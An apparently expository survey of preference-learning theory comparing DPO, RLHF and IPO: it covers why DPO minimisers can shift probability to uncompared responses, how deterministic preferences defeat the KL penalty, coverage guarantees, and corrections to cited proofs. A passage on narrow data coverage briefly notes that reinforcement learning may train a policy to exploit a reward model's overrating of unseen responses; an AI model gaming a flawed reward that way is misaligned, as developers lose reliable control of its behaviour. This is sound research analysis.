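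Stating the result in terms of limits avoids both problems. The DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r for every finite reward. As d grows, the RLHF policies approach (1, 0, 0) and their DPO loss approaches zero, while y3 has a probability of exactly zero whatever finite score the reward model gives it. The DPO loss also approaches zero along the policies (0.1, b, 0.9 − b) as b approaches zero, but these policies all have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. The contrast that Xu and colleagues wanted to show therefore holds, although their proof skips the step.

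Statisticians knew of this problem long before DPO. Holliday and colleagues show that the DPO objective is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood with (π/π_ref)^β in place of each item's strength, so results about ranking players or products carry over. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe two ways the maximum likelihood estimate can fail to exist. An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score, and if no comparison links two groups of items, the data cannot rank an item in one group against an item in the other. They credit Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with proving that a unique solution exists exactly when chains of wins connect all the items. Both failures occur in the three-response example, where y1 is undefeated and y3 has no link to the other two.

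### What each feature of the example contributes

The example combines a comparison that has only ever come out one way with a response that π_ref never produces. These have separate effects.

The probability of y2 goes to zero because y1 wins every comparison. If y1 had won three comparisons out of four, the loss would be smallest where (a/b)^β = 3, so at β = 1 the policy would give y2 a third of the probability of y1. This would keep y2 in the policy's support, although the loss would still not determine the total a + b. Kim and colleagues state as a general observation that a minimiser of the DPO loss gives positive probability to every compared response that π_ref can produce. The example contradicts this, since y2 has a reference probability of 0.5 and ends at zero. Their conclusion differs because they assume a finite true reward and average over all the judgements it could generate,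 so every response wins some of its comparisons.

Because π_ref gives y3 zero probability, developers who sample the compared responses from π_ref never draw it, so it never appears in a pair and no term of the loss rises with its probability. By a lemma of Kim and colleagues, multiplying any minimiser's probabilities on the compared responses by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the other responses in any way produces another minimiser, because the ratios within pairs do not change. Applying a factor of 0.1 to (1, 0, 0) and giving the rest to y3 produces the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9).

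*C2-DPO* (2025) explains that this freedom exists because each pair involves two probabilities and minimising the loss imposes only one condition on them. *Rethinking DPO* gives the special case where the rejected response has zero probability, which optimises the objective whatever probability the preferred response has. Strictly, the preferred response must have a probability above zero, since the ratio is undefined if both are zero.

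The same thing can happen with many pairs. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability is then a global minimiser of the DPO loss. With 1,000 pairs, a policy could give each preferred response a probability of one in a million and put the remaining 99.9% on responses absent from the dataset. This holds for every positive β. They say that β can slow the optimiser's approach to such a solution but cannot change where it ends.

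Fisch and colleagues think this setting is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets often hold only one or a few judgements per pair, while models have billions of parameters. The number of people who judge each pair makes a large difference to whether the solution is unique. A prompt with a single comparison can never have the chains of wins that a unique solution requires, but Holliday and colleagues found them in 1,320 of 1,399 sets of judgements in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human comparisons.

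Fisch and colleagues also assume that π_ref gives every response a positive probability, so a minimiser can move nearly all its probability to unseen responses even when π_ref rules nothing out. The contrast with RLHF depends on π_ref giving y3 a probability of exactly zero. If π_ref gave y3 any positive probability, reward models that fitted the comparison equally well could give it any finite score, and RLHF could then give it any probability strictly between zero and one. DPO's minimisers would have the same range plus exactly zero, and so only slightly more freedom than RLHF.

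### Narrow data coverage as the cause

Xu and colleagues say the root cause is the preference dataset's narrow coverage, which harms both DPO and PPO. A reward model trained on few responses may give a high score to one it has never seen, and reinforcement learning may then train the policy to exploit the error. DPO has no separate reward model, but the same lack of data lets the policy itself favour unseen responses. In their view, PPO's advantages are that it can use prompts without comparisons and that the KL penalty applies to the new responses it generates for them.

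In the slides for their talk on the paper, Xu and colleagues add a reward model to the example. It scores y1 at 1, y2 at 0 and y3 at 10, so it badly overrates the response it never saw. PPO still gives y3 zero probability. (These scores would not quite give the policy (1, 0, 0) shown beside them. At β = 1 the exact solution is 0.73 for y1 and 0.27 for y2.)

RLHF avoids y3 in this version only because the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. If that probability is 0.01 instead, with the rest split evenly between y1 and y2 and the same scores and β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy produces y3 about 99% of the time. This supports the claim that poor coverage harms both methods and weakens the example as a general argument for PPO.

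For a response outside the support, the problem lies as much in the form of the DPO loss as in the amount of data. In the original example, any further comparisons sampled from π_ref would be between y1 and y2, so y3 would remain unconstrained. Adding y3 to the dataset from another source would make the loss undefined, because π_ref(y3) = 0.

### Two objections from Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues accept that the example separates DPO from RLHF, but they raise two objections to its assumptions and then offer their own construction.

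The example lets DPO's reward learning make arbitrarily large errors. At β = 0.1, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has an implicit reward of −0.16 for y1, minus infinity for y2 and plus infinity for y3. Song and colleagues measure the error by averaging the squared difference between the implicit and true rewards over responses from π_ref. Since y2 makes up half of those responses, the average is infinite for any finite true reward. A critic could object that a method that learned the reward so badly was bound to produce a bad policy, and that the example doesn't show how DPO behaves when it learns the reward well.

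Their other objection is that the example, as they read it, assumes a deterministic preference, meaning that judges would prefer y1 to y2 every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model this requires an infinite gap between the true rewards, but Song and colleagues assume that no true reward exceeds a fixed bound R in absolute value, so the gap is at most 2R. With R = 1, y2 would win at least about 12% of its comparisons with y1, and a large enough dataset would include some of those wins.

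## Deterministic preferences and what they do to the KL penalty

The infinite reward gap behind a deterministic preference also disables the KL penalty in both RLHF and DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue this using two responses, y and y', of which judges always choose y. Because the gap is infinite, the closed-form solution gives y' a probability of zero for any value of β. Setting β to 1,000 to keep the policy almost identical to π_ref therefore produces the same policy as setting it to 0.001.

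The reverse KL divergence can't prevent this because it stays finite when the policy drops a response. Suppose π_ref gives y' a probability of q, and the policy sets that probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Every remaining response then has a density ratio of 1/(1 − q), so the divergence is −log(1 − q). This is 0.69 nats if q is 0.5 and 0.01 nats if q is 0.01. The penalty is still finite after multiplication by any β, but if the reward for y' is minus infinity, any policy that keeps y' has an expected reward of minus infinity.

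Deterministic preferences therefore remove all probability from part of the reference policy's support, but they do not by themselves move probability outside it. Under RLHF's objective, the probability that y' loses goes to responses that π_ref already produces. In the example from Xu and colleagues, y1 gains all the probability that y2 loses.

### How β loses its effect

As long as y' wins occasionally, β still matters. Let p be the rate at which judges prefer y, and let π_ref give y and y' a probability of 0.5 each. At the optimum, the odds of y over y' are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), which gives y the following probabilities:

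| β | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the penalty as weakening as preferences become more deterministic. That is right, but with a large β it weakens slowly until preferences are almost deterministic. At β = 10, a response that loses 9,999 comparisons out of 10,000 still keeps 28% of the probability. Its share falls below 1% only when the preference probability p is within about 10^-20 of 1, and reaches zero when p is exactly 1. The argument is therefore most serious if something makes moderate preferences look certain.

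### Bounded rewards and finite labels

Song and colleagues' limit of R on the absolute value of true rewards keeps every preference probability between σ(−2R) and σ(2R). How much this excludes depends on R:

| R | Range of preference probabilities | Average number of comparisons before the worse response wins, at the widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 8.4 |
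| 2 | 0.018 to 0.982 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.00005 to 0.99995 | 22,000 |

Assumptions of this kind are common in the theory. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assumes the true reward lies between 0 and a constant R_max, so the largest gap is R_max rather than 2R. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes it lies between 0 and 1 and uses the bound to keep the slope of the logistic function above 1/(2e), or about 0.18, so that a small error in the preference probability means a small error in the reward. Yang and colleagues need a similar condition, non-degenerate preferences, to guarantee that a modified version of DPO matches a constrained form of RLHF.

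Without such a condition, nearly equal preference probabilities can imply very different policies. Preference rates of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by less than one part in a thousand, but they correspond to reward gaps of 6.9 and 9.2. At β = 0.1, the odds of the better response in the two optimal policies differ by a factor of about 10^10.

A bound on the true reward therefore rules out deterministic preferences in the population of all possible judgements, but not in a dataset. A pair with one label has an observed preference rate of 1, whether the true rate is 0.99 or 0.51. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.8, which can easily look like 1 when a pair has only a few labels. At that rate, three labels all favour the better response 51% of the time and all favour the worse one 1% of the time. Five labels all agree 33% of the time, and ten labels 11% of the time.

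A single label can also mark the worse response as the winner. If the better response has a true preference rate of 0.8 in each of 10,000 pairs and each pair has one label, about 2,000 labels are wrong. If no response appears in more than one pair, fitting the labels exactly gives the better response zero probability under the policy in each of those 2,000 pairs.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) notes that some public datasets contain only two responses and one label for each prompt. It shows that on such data β has as little effect on the solutions of f-DPO as on those of DPO. f-DPO is a family of methods that replace the reverse KL divergence in RLHF's objective with another divergence, but this change does not help if the loss is still minimized by an infinite gap.

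One-sided labels can still produce a finite reward gap. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and both RLHF and DPO return π_ref. If judges label each of the three pairs once and choose at random, such a cycle appears one time in four. It appears less often if they have real preferences.

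More data solves the problem only if it adds labels to the same responses. When judges keep comparing a fixed set of responses, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones. But if every new pair contains two new responses, each pair remains as one-sided as before, however large the dataset grows.

### RLHF fails in the same way when it fits the reward exactly

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so an exact fit has the same infinite gaps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds and three responses have small true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once.

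The third response loses its only comparison 73% of the time, which puts its fitted reward infinitely far below that of the first. The other 27% of the time it wins, and its fitted reward is infinitely far above. When it wins, the optimal RLHF policy always produces it, whatever the value of β, provided π_ref gives it nonzero probability. Its true reward is 0, although a response with a reward of 1 had appeared in every comparison.

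Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset size above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which the fitted reward model's loss on new comparisons has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the true reward's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The true rewards stay between 0 and 1, so bounding them does not prevent the failure. It happens because the labels are unevenly distributed.

### Whether underfitted reward models protect RLHF

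Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest why RLHF may handle deterministic preferences better than DPO in practice. When the observed preference rates are all 0 or 1, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but developers regularise their reward models. This leaves the reward model underfitted, with finite gaps between rewards, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection. They present this as an observation about practice, and their experiments compare only DPO and IPO.

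Common practice fits their account. According to Zhu and colleagues, developers can generally train a reward model for only one pass over the data, because its loss on held-out comparisons may rise after that. Fisch and colleagues add that any reward model with real-valued outputs gives the losing response some chance of winning, which is enough to avoid solutions where the policy gives that response a probability of exactly zero.

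But a finite gap can still be large. With β = 0.1 and a uniform π_ref over two responses, the losing response keeps at least 10% of the probability only if the fitted gap is at most 0.22, which corresponds to a 55% preference for the winner. A badly underfitted reward model could therefore still produce a nearly deterministic policy. Underfitting makes β effective again, but developers still need to choose a β large enough for the gaps the model has learned.

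In experiments that bear on this explanation, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs, then trained the policy so that its implicit reward gaps matched the reward model's gaps on the same pairs. Like RLHF, this method uses a separate reward model, but it involves no reinforcement learning. In their main test, they used 30,000 pairs of summaries and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of pairs. At six of the seven settings, the policy trained through a reward model achieved significantly higher reward than those trained with DPO or IPO.

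The exception was 60%, close to that dataset's natural rate of 61%. In a separate test on dialogue data without any added bias, the method won and lost equal shares of its direct comparisons with DPO, 48.2% each. The results suggest that an explicit reward model helps most when the preference data are skewed. If underfitting were the main advantage of a separate reward model, some benefit should also have appeared in the dialogue test. The results are not a clean test of underfitting, however, because the method also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one.

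*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem. It lists as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models that their preference probabilities converge to 1. Its method adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss so that the best fit is finite. This seems to conflict with the idea that reward models are reliably underfitted, but it is consistent with the mechanism. The logistic loss keeps widening the reward gaps for as long as training continues, so whether a reward model is underfitted depends on when and how developers stop training it.

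In practice, DPO policies often do stay near π_ref, and stay nearer as β rises. Hu and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, weight decay and other limits that developers put on training, and they prove that such limits can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a simulation with three responses, they added the same penalty on the policy to both methods. The two methods gave almost identical policies without the penalty, but the distance between the policies grew considerably as the penalty was strengthened. A DPO policy that stays close to π_ref because training stopped early is therefore not, in general, the policy that optimises RLHF's objective.

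*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation of RLHF's advantage, that learning an explicit reward takes less data. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, the error in RLHF's learned reward from n comparisons is at most of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's can be at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of about 100. The paper also finds that RLHF's advantage over an online version of DPO grows with the scale of the rewards, which it tests at 0.4, 1 and 4. Larger rewards also make preferences more nearly deterministic, so this finding alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

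The evidence supports the narrower claim that a separate reward model gives developers an extra control. They can stop training the reward model early, then fully optimise the policy under the KL penalty. With DPO, a single stopping point determines both how closely the policy fits the preference labels and how far it moves from the reference policy.

### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) so that a deterministic preference would no longer demand an infinite gap. They start from a family of objectives that reward a response according to some non-decreasing function Ψ of the probability that it beats another response:

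E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π, y' comes from the sampling distribution μ, and τ plays the role of β. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds have no upper limit. They also reward an improvement from 99% to 99.6% as much as one from 50% to 73%, since both add 1.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so the reward of a response is its average win rate against μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The bounds for RLHF with a bounded reward therefore apply to the optimal IPO policy for any preferences. Its KL divergence from π_ref is at most 1/τ, and no response's probability can increase by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). Every response that π_ref can produce keeps a positive probability, because the rewards are finite.

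For two responses with a uniform π_ref and μ, the optimal IPO policy gives response y a probability of σ((p − 0.5)/τ), where p is the probability that y is preferred to the other response. If y is always preferred, its probability under the policy is σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. DPO gives y a probability of 1 in all three cases.

IPO is also much less sensitive to having too few labels. Suppose the true preference rate for y is 0.8, but the few available labels all favor y. At τ = 10, overestimating the rate as 1 raises the IPO policy's probability of y from 0.507 to 0.512, while at β = 10 it raises the DPO policy's from 0.53 to 1.

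### The IPO loss

Estimating win rates and then running reinforcement learning would be expensive, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive a loss that uses the preference dataset directly. Let h be the log-ratio that also appears in the DPO loss:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

At the optimum, the log-ratio h for any two responses equals the difference between their win rates, divided by τ. These win rates are unknown, but individual labels can be used in their place because h is a sum of one term for each response. The derivation assumes that both responses are drawn independently from μ, so averaging a response's labels over the responses it is compared with recovers its win rate.

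Each comparison enters the loss twice, with a target of 1/τ for the winner against the loser and a target of 0 for the loser against the winner. Adding the two squared errors and dropping a constant leaves

L_IPO(π) = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²].

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, but the IPO loss starts to rise once h exceeds 1/(2τ). If π gave the rejected response zero probability and the preferred one a positive probability, h and the IPO loss would both be infinite. IPO therefore prevents training from removing compared responses from the policy's support.

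In one simulation, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three responses once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. They gave the policy a separate score for each response, trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated every run ten times. DPO always converged on a policy that answers only A, at every value of τ. IPO stayed close to π_ref when τ was large. Solving the IPO loss exactly for a uniform π_ref gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

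They also report that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if the response never wins. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data because most responses appear in few comparisons. The result matches the theory's prediction, but the dataset printed for this experiment can't have produced it. That dataset contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A, so neither loss has any gradient with respect to C's score. It is probably a misprint for a dataset in which C loses at least once.

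A last example has four responses and preferences that no ranking can fully explain. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the extreme 99% preference, but that can't be the whole explanation. If judges compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth response and 50% for the first. DPO would then also choose the fourth, so its reported choice must depend on something else, such as unequal sampling of the pairs.

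### What IPO's fixed target costs

Because IPO's target gap is fixed, more evidence for a ranking can make the policy less confident in it. Fisch and colleagues consider a chain in which each response beats the one below it, then add all the comparisons the ranking implies, such as the top response beating the bottom one. The added comparisons should make the ranking more certain, but IPO uses the same target gap for every pair, so comparing the top and bottom responses directly pulls their scores together. With three responses, the gap between top and bottom falls from 2 times the target to 1.33 times, and with ten it falls from 9 times to 1.8 times.

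Hu and colleagues confirm IPO's main advantage in more general terms. As τ grows, the policy that minimises the IPO loss approaches π_ref, and as τ falls to zero, it approaches a policy that always gives the best response. DPO behaves this way only if every preference rate in the data is strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, neither loss can improve the policy on prompts where π_ref is poor without making it worse on prompts where π_ref is already ideal, because each loss applies the same regularisation to all prompts.

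### The uniqueness theorem

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss, averaged over all comparisons that μ could generate, has a single minimum, which is the optimal policy for IPO's objective. The proof writes the policy as a softmax over scores s(y), which makes the loss quadratic in the scores. Its curvature comes from the terms

μ(y) μ(y') (s(y) − s(y'))².

These are all zero only if every score changes by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged, so there is only one best policy. By the same reasoning, a finite dataset has a unique solution if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of responses, regardless of which response won each comparison. For the DPO loss to have a unique solution, chains of wins must connect each pair in both directions.

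The theorem applies only to policies with the same support as μ and π_ref. It assumes that the policy stays within the reference policy's support, so it cannot show that training with IPO keeps it there.

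## Whether bounded rewards and small reward error remove the problem

The example from Xu and colleagues relied on a response that never lost a comparison and on an implicit reward with infinite error. The problem remains without either, because multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor s below 1 leaves the DPO loss unchanged and frees a share 1 − s of their probability for responses that nobody compared.

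The reference policy is again (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it never produces y3. Suppose the true rewards of y1 and y2 are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Judges then prefer y1 to y2 73% of the time. Suppose also that they label the pair so often that the observed rate equals the true one.

| s | y1 | y2 | y3 | DPO loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (RLHF optimum) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.1 | 0.582 | minus infinity |
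| 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.8 | 0.582 | minus infinity |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.582 | minus infinity |

No policy can have a loss below 0.582, because judges disagree and so even the true preference probabilities cannot predict every label. All four policies reach this minimum. The loss therefore does not distinguish the optimal policy from one that nearly always answers y3, even though the reward is bounded, the preferences are random and the data are unlimited. More labels would only make the 73% estimate more precise, and that figure determines only the ratio of y1 to y2.

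*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this freedom to rescale "likelihood underdetermination" and attributes it to DPO's simplified version of a regularising term. The complete term removes the freedom by determining the density ratio of responses that nobody compared, but only if the sampling distribution μ gives every response a positive probability. That condition fails here because y3 has zero probability under μ. Computing the term exactly would also require going through every response that μ could produce.

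### A small error on average

The rescaled policies have exactly the right reward gap between y1 and y2, but one could still object that their implicit rewards are wrong in absolute terms. At s = 0.2, the implicit reward of each compared response is 1.61 lower than under the optimal policy. Song and colleagues constructed a counterexample that avoids this objection.

They assume that the true reward r never exceeds R in absolute value, which excludes deterministic preferences, and that developers sample the compared responses from π_ref. They also assume that DPO learns the reward well, in the sense that

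E_{y∼π_ref}[ ( β log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) Z) ) − r(y) )² ] ≤ ε,

where Z is the normalising constant of the optimal policy. In words, the implicit reward must be close to the true reward on average over the responses that π_ref produces.

Preference data cannot justify an assumption this strong, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Even a very large dataset leaves an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. Song and colleagues acknowledge this but set the constant to zero to show that DPO can fail even under that assumption.

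The constant matters because multiplying the probabilities of all compared responses by s adds β log s to each one's implicit reward. If the constant is free, s can take any value, and 99.9% of the probability can move outside the support with no measured error. If the constant and the error are both zero, y1 and y2 must have the same probabilities as under the optimal policy, which sum to one, so y3 has probability zero. Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 covers a zero constant with an error slightly above zero.

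Global coverage means that some constant C limits the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every policy in the class. No such constant exists in the example, because the ratio has a zero denominator for any policy that ever answers y3. Without global coverage, at least one policy meets the accuracy condition and has an objective value J of minus infinity (Proposition 4.1).

To see how the proof works, subtract β log Z from every reward, which changes no preference and makes the new Z equal to 1. The optimal policy is then π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Now let the implicit reward be too low by √ε for both y1 and y2. The mean squared error is exactly ε, and each response has the probability

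π(y) = π_r(y) exp(−√ε/β).

The probabilities of y1 and y2 therefore add up to exp(−√ε/β) instead of 1, and the remaining 1 − exp(−√ε/β) has to go to y3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the policy in the example becomes (0.662, 0.243, 0.095). The share that leaves the support depends on β as well as ε:

| Mean squared error ε | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
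| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A smaller β makes the same error in reward produce a larger error in probability, because the policy depends on the reward divided by β. Cutting β by a factor of ten without increasing the share outside requires a mean squared error a hundred times smaller. In the standard bound that Song and colleagues use, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so this would take about a hundred times as much data. The bound applies only to differences in reward, and more data would not bring the constant to zero.

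The accuracy condition allows a policy to place more probability outside the reference policy's support than the one in the proof does. Suppose that π_ref gives y1 a probability of 0.01 and y2 a probability of 0.99, that their rewards are 1 and −1, and that β = 0.1. The optimal policy almost always answers y1. An implicit reward that is right for y2 but too low by 1 for y1 has a mean squared error of only 0.01, because y1 has 1% of the weight in the average. The resulting policy gives y1 a probability of about e^-10 and places 99.995% of its probability outside the support. Here, however, the gap between the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 is also wrong, so enough labels would rule the policy out.

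Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could output the policy that Song and colleagues describe. The scaling argument shows that it could if π can be any distribution. The proof lowers both implicit rewards by the same amount, so the gap between them stays correct and the policy is the optimal one rescaled by s = exp(−√ε/β). This policy therefore minimises the DPO loss exactly, even with unlimited data.

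The objection is stronger for restricted policy classes, which Gopalan and colleagues study. In their three-response example, a single parameter sets all three probabilities, so the ratio of the first two determines the third, and no rescaling is possible. The proposition also concerns only whether a bad policy exists among those that meet the accuracy condition. A good one exists among them too, and the proof does not address which of them gradient descent would reach.

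### What an objective of minus infinity hides

Assigning any nonzero probability outside the reference policy's support makes the KL divergence infinite. A policy that answers y3 once in a billion attempts therefore has the same objective value as one that always answers y3, so the proposition doesn't show how much damage DPO does.

The objective also does not account for how good y3 is. If R = 1, the true reward of y3 is between −1 and 1. The optimal policy in the example earns an average reward of 0.73 at β = 1. With ε = 0.01, the policy from the proof earns between 0.57 and 0.76, so it can earn more than the optimal policy and still have an objective of minus infinity. At β = 0.1, the range widens to between −0.26 and 1.00, compared with 1.00 for the optimal policy.

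Moving a share q of the probability to y3 changes the average reward by at most 2Rq. In the construction from the proof, q is at most √ε/β, so the loss of reward goes to zero as the error does. A sufficiently accurate absolute reward therefore solves the problem as measured by average reward, although the KL divergence stays infinite. With a free constant, q can be close to 1 even when the error is zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small loss.

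Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure performance by average true reward alone. They assume that π_ref gives every response a positive probability, and by convention they assign the worst possible DPO objective to any policy that leaves the support. This convention is not part of the ordinary DPO loss, and it rules out by definition the policies in Proposition 4.1, which comes from a different paper.

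DPO can still do badly under these assumptions, as one of their examples demonstrates. For a dataset of 100 comparisons, the reference policy has these probabilities:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The learner has to choose between the true reward and the mistaken one. About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the 200 samples, and both rewards fit the data equally well. If DPO then learns the mistaken reward, at β = 0.1 the policy gives the bad response 60% of the time and has an average reward of 0.20, below π_ref's 0.255.

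This failure occurs with bounded rewards and a policy that stays within the reference policy's support. RLHF with the same mistaken reward would return the same policy, so the failure does not distinguish the two methods.

### The same result for IPO

IPO's bounded rewards and fixed target gap do not help with responses that appear in no comparison. Song and colleagues show in Proposition 4.2 that IPO policies can also have an objective value of minus infinity.

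For IPO they assume perfect learning: the returned policy minimises the loss averaged over all the comparisons that π_ref could generate. With π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0), this loss depends on the policy only through log(π(y1)/π(y2)). Minimising it fixes that ratio and leaves the total probability of y1 and y2 free. If judges prefer y1 73% of the time and the penalty weight is 1, the best ratio is e^0.231, or 1.26. The policies (0.557, 0.443, 0) and (0.111, 0.089, 0.8) both minimise the loss. (The printed proof sets the log-ratio to p/β, where p is the probability that judges prefer y1. It should be (p − ½)/β, but the argument works with either value.)

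Song and colleagues conjecture that the same weakness affects other methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons. The scaling argument supports this conjecture for any loss that uses only log-ratios between compared responses. It does not apply to a loss that includes a response's own probability, because rescaling would change that loss.

### What coverage guarantees

Two further theorems from Song and colleagues describe when each method does perform well. Theorem 4.1 applies to DPO. If global coverage holds with a constant C_glo and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε, then

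J(π_r) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε).

Theorem 4.2 gives RLHF a similar guarantee under partial coverage, which limits the density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. It assumes that the learned reward never exceeds R' in absolute value, so that the 2R'/β bound on the divergence applies. If C_par is the largest density ratio among policies within that divergence, then

J(π_r) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_par √ε).

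The proofs have the same structure. Each method returns a policy π that is optimal for its own learned reward r̂. Comparing the two objectives therefore cancels the KL penalties and gives

J(π_r) − J(π) ≤ E[ (r(y) − r̂(y)) − (r(y') − r̂(y')) ],

where y comes from the truly optimal policy and y' from the trained one. The trained policy falls short only to the extent that r̂ undervalues the best policy's responses or overvalues its own.

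The accuracy assumption, however, measures the error on responses from π_ref. Switching from π_ref to the trained and optimal policies can multiply the mean squared error by the largest density ratio once for each response, so by C². Taking the square root gives C√ε. For RLHF, both policies need to lie within the permitted divergence. The bound on r̂ ensures this for the trained policy, and the bound on the true reward ensures it for the optimal policy, provided R is no larger than R'.

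With R' = 1, the constants for the three-response example are as follows, first with y3 outside the support and then with a reference probability of 0.01:

| π_ref | C_glo, for DPO | C_par at β = 1 | C_par at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | no finite constant | 2 | 2 |
| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 100 | 58 | 100 |

In the first row, only RLHF has a useful guarantee. If π_ref gives y3 a probability of just 1%, this difference nearly disappears. At β = 0.1, the theorem's bound on RLHF's divergence is 20 nats, but no policy can be more than log 100 = 4.6 nats from this π_ref. Partial coverage therefore includes every policy and is equivalent to global coverage.

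The table also clarifies what Song and colleagues mean by calling global coverage necessary for DPO. Their counterexample requires a reference probability of exactly zero. If y3 had a reference probability of one in a billion, global coverage would hold with a constant of a billion, and no policy would have an infinite divergence. Proposition 4.1 would then not apply, although a guarantee with such a large constant would be nearly worthless.

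Partial coverage can also give almost no useful guarantee. Suppose RLHF's reward model gives the correct reward of 0 to every response except one, which π_ref produces once in 10,000 attempts. The true reward of that response is −1, but the model gives it +1. The mean squared error is only 0.0004. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the learned reward produces the bad response 69% of the time, and its objective falls 1.26 short of the best possible. The theorem still holds, but C_par√ε is above 100, so the bound is too loose to rule out this failure.

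Song and colleagues use a similarly rare response to show that DPO's accuracy condition does not limit the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), either. If a response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n, it adds only 1/n² to the mean squared error but raises the forward divergence to at least about n/β − 4 log n. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, a mean squared error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 91 nats. The policy then almost always gives a response that π_ref produces once in 10,000 attempts.

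They also considered whether RLHF could succeed under a still weaker condition, in which π_ref needs to cover only the optimal policy. They conjecture that it could not, because the KL penalty is too weak. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on linear policies, write that the performance of both PPO and DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for its own variants of DPO. The guarantee for its KL version depends on worst-case coverage, whereas the guarantee for a version with a stronger penalty depends only on how well π_ref covers the optimal policy. The difference is small if the class contains only policies near π_ref.

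Later theory has nevertheless kept Song and colleagues' distinction. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires global coverage when it extends its results to DPO, on the grounds that DPO can fail under partial coverage. A version based on the forward KL divergence also requires a condition that keeps π_ref/π away from zero.

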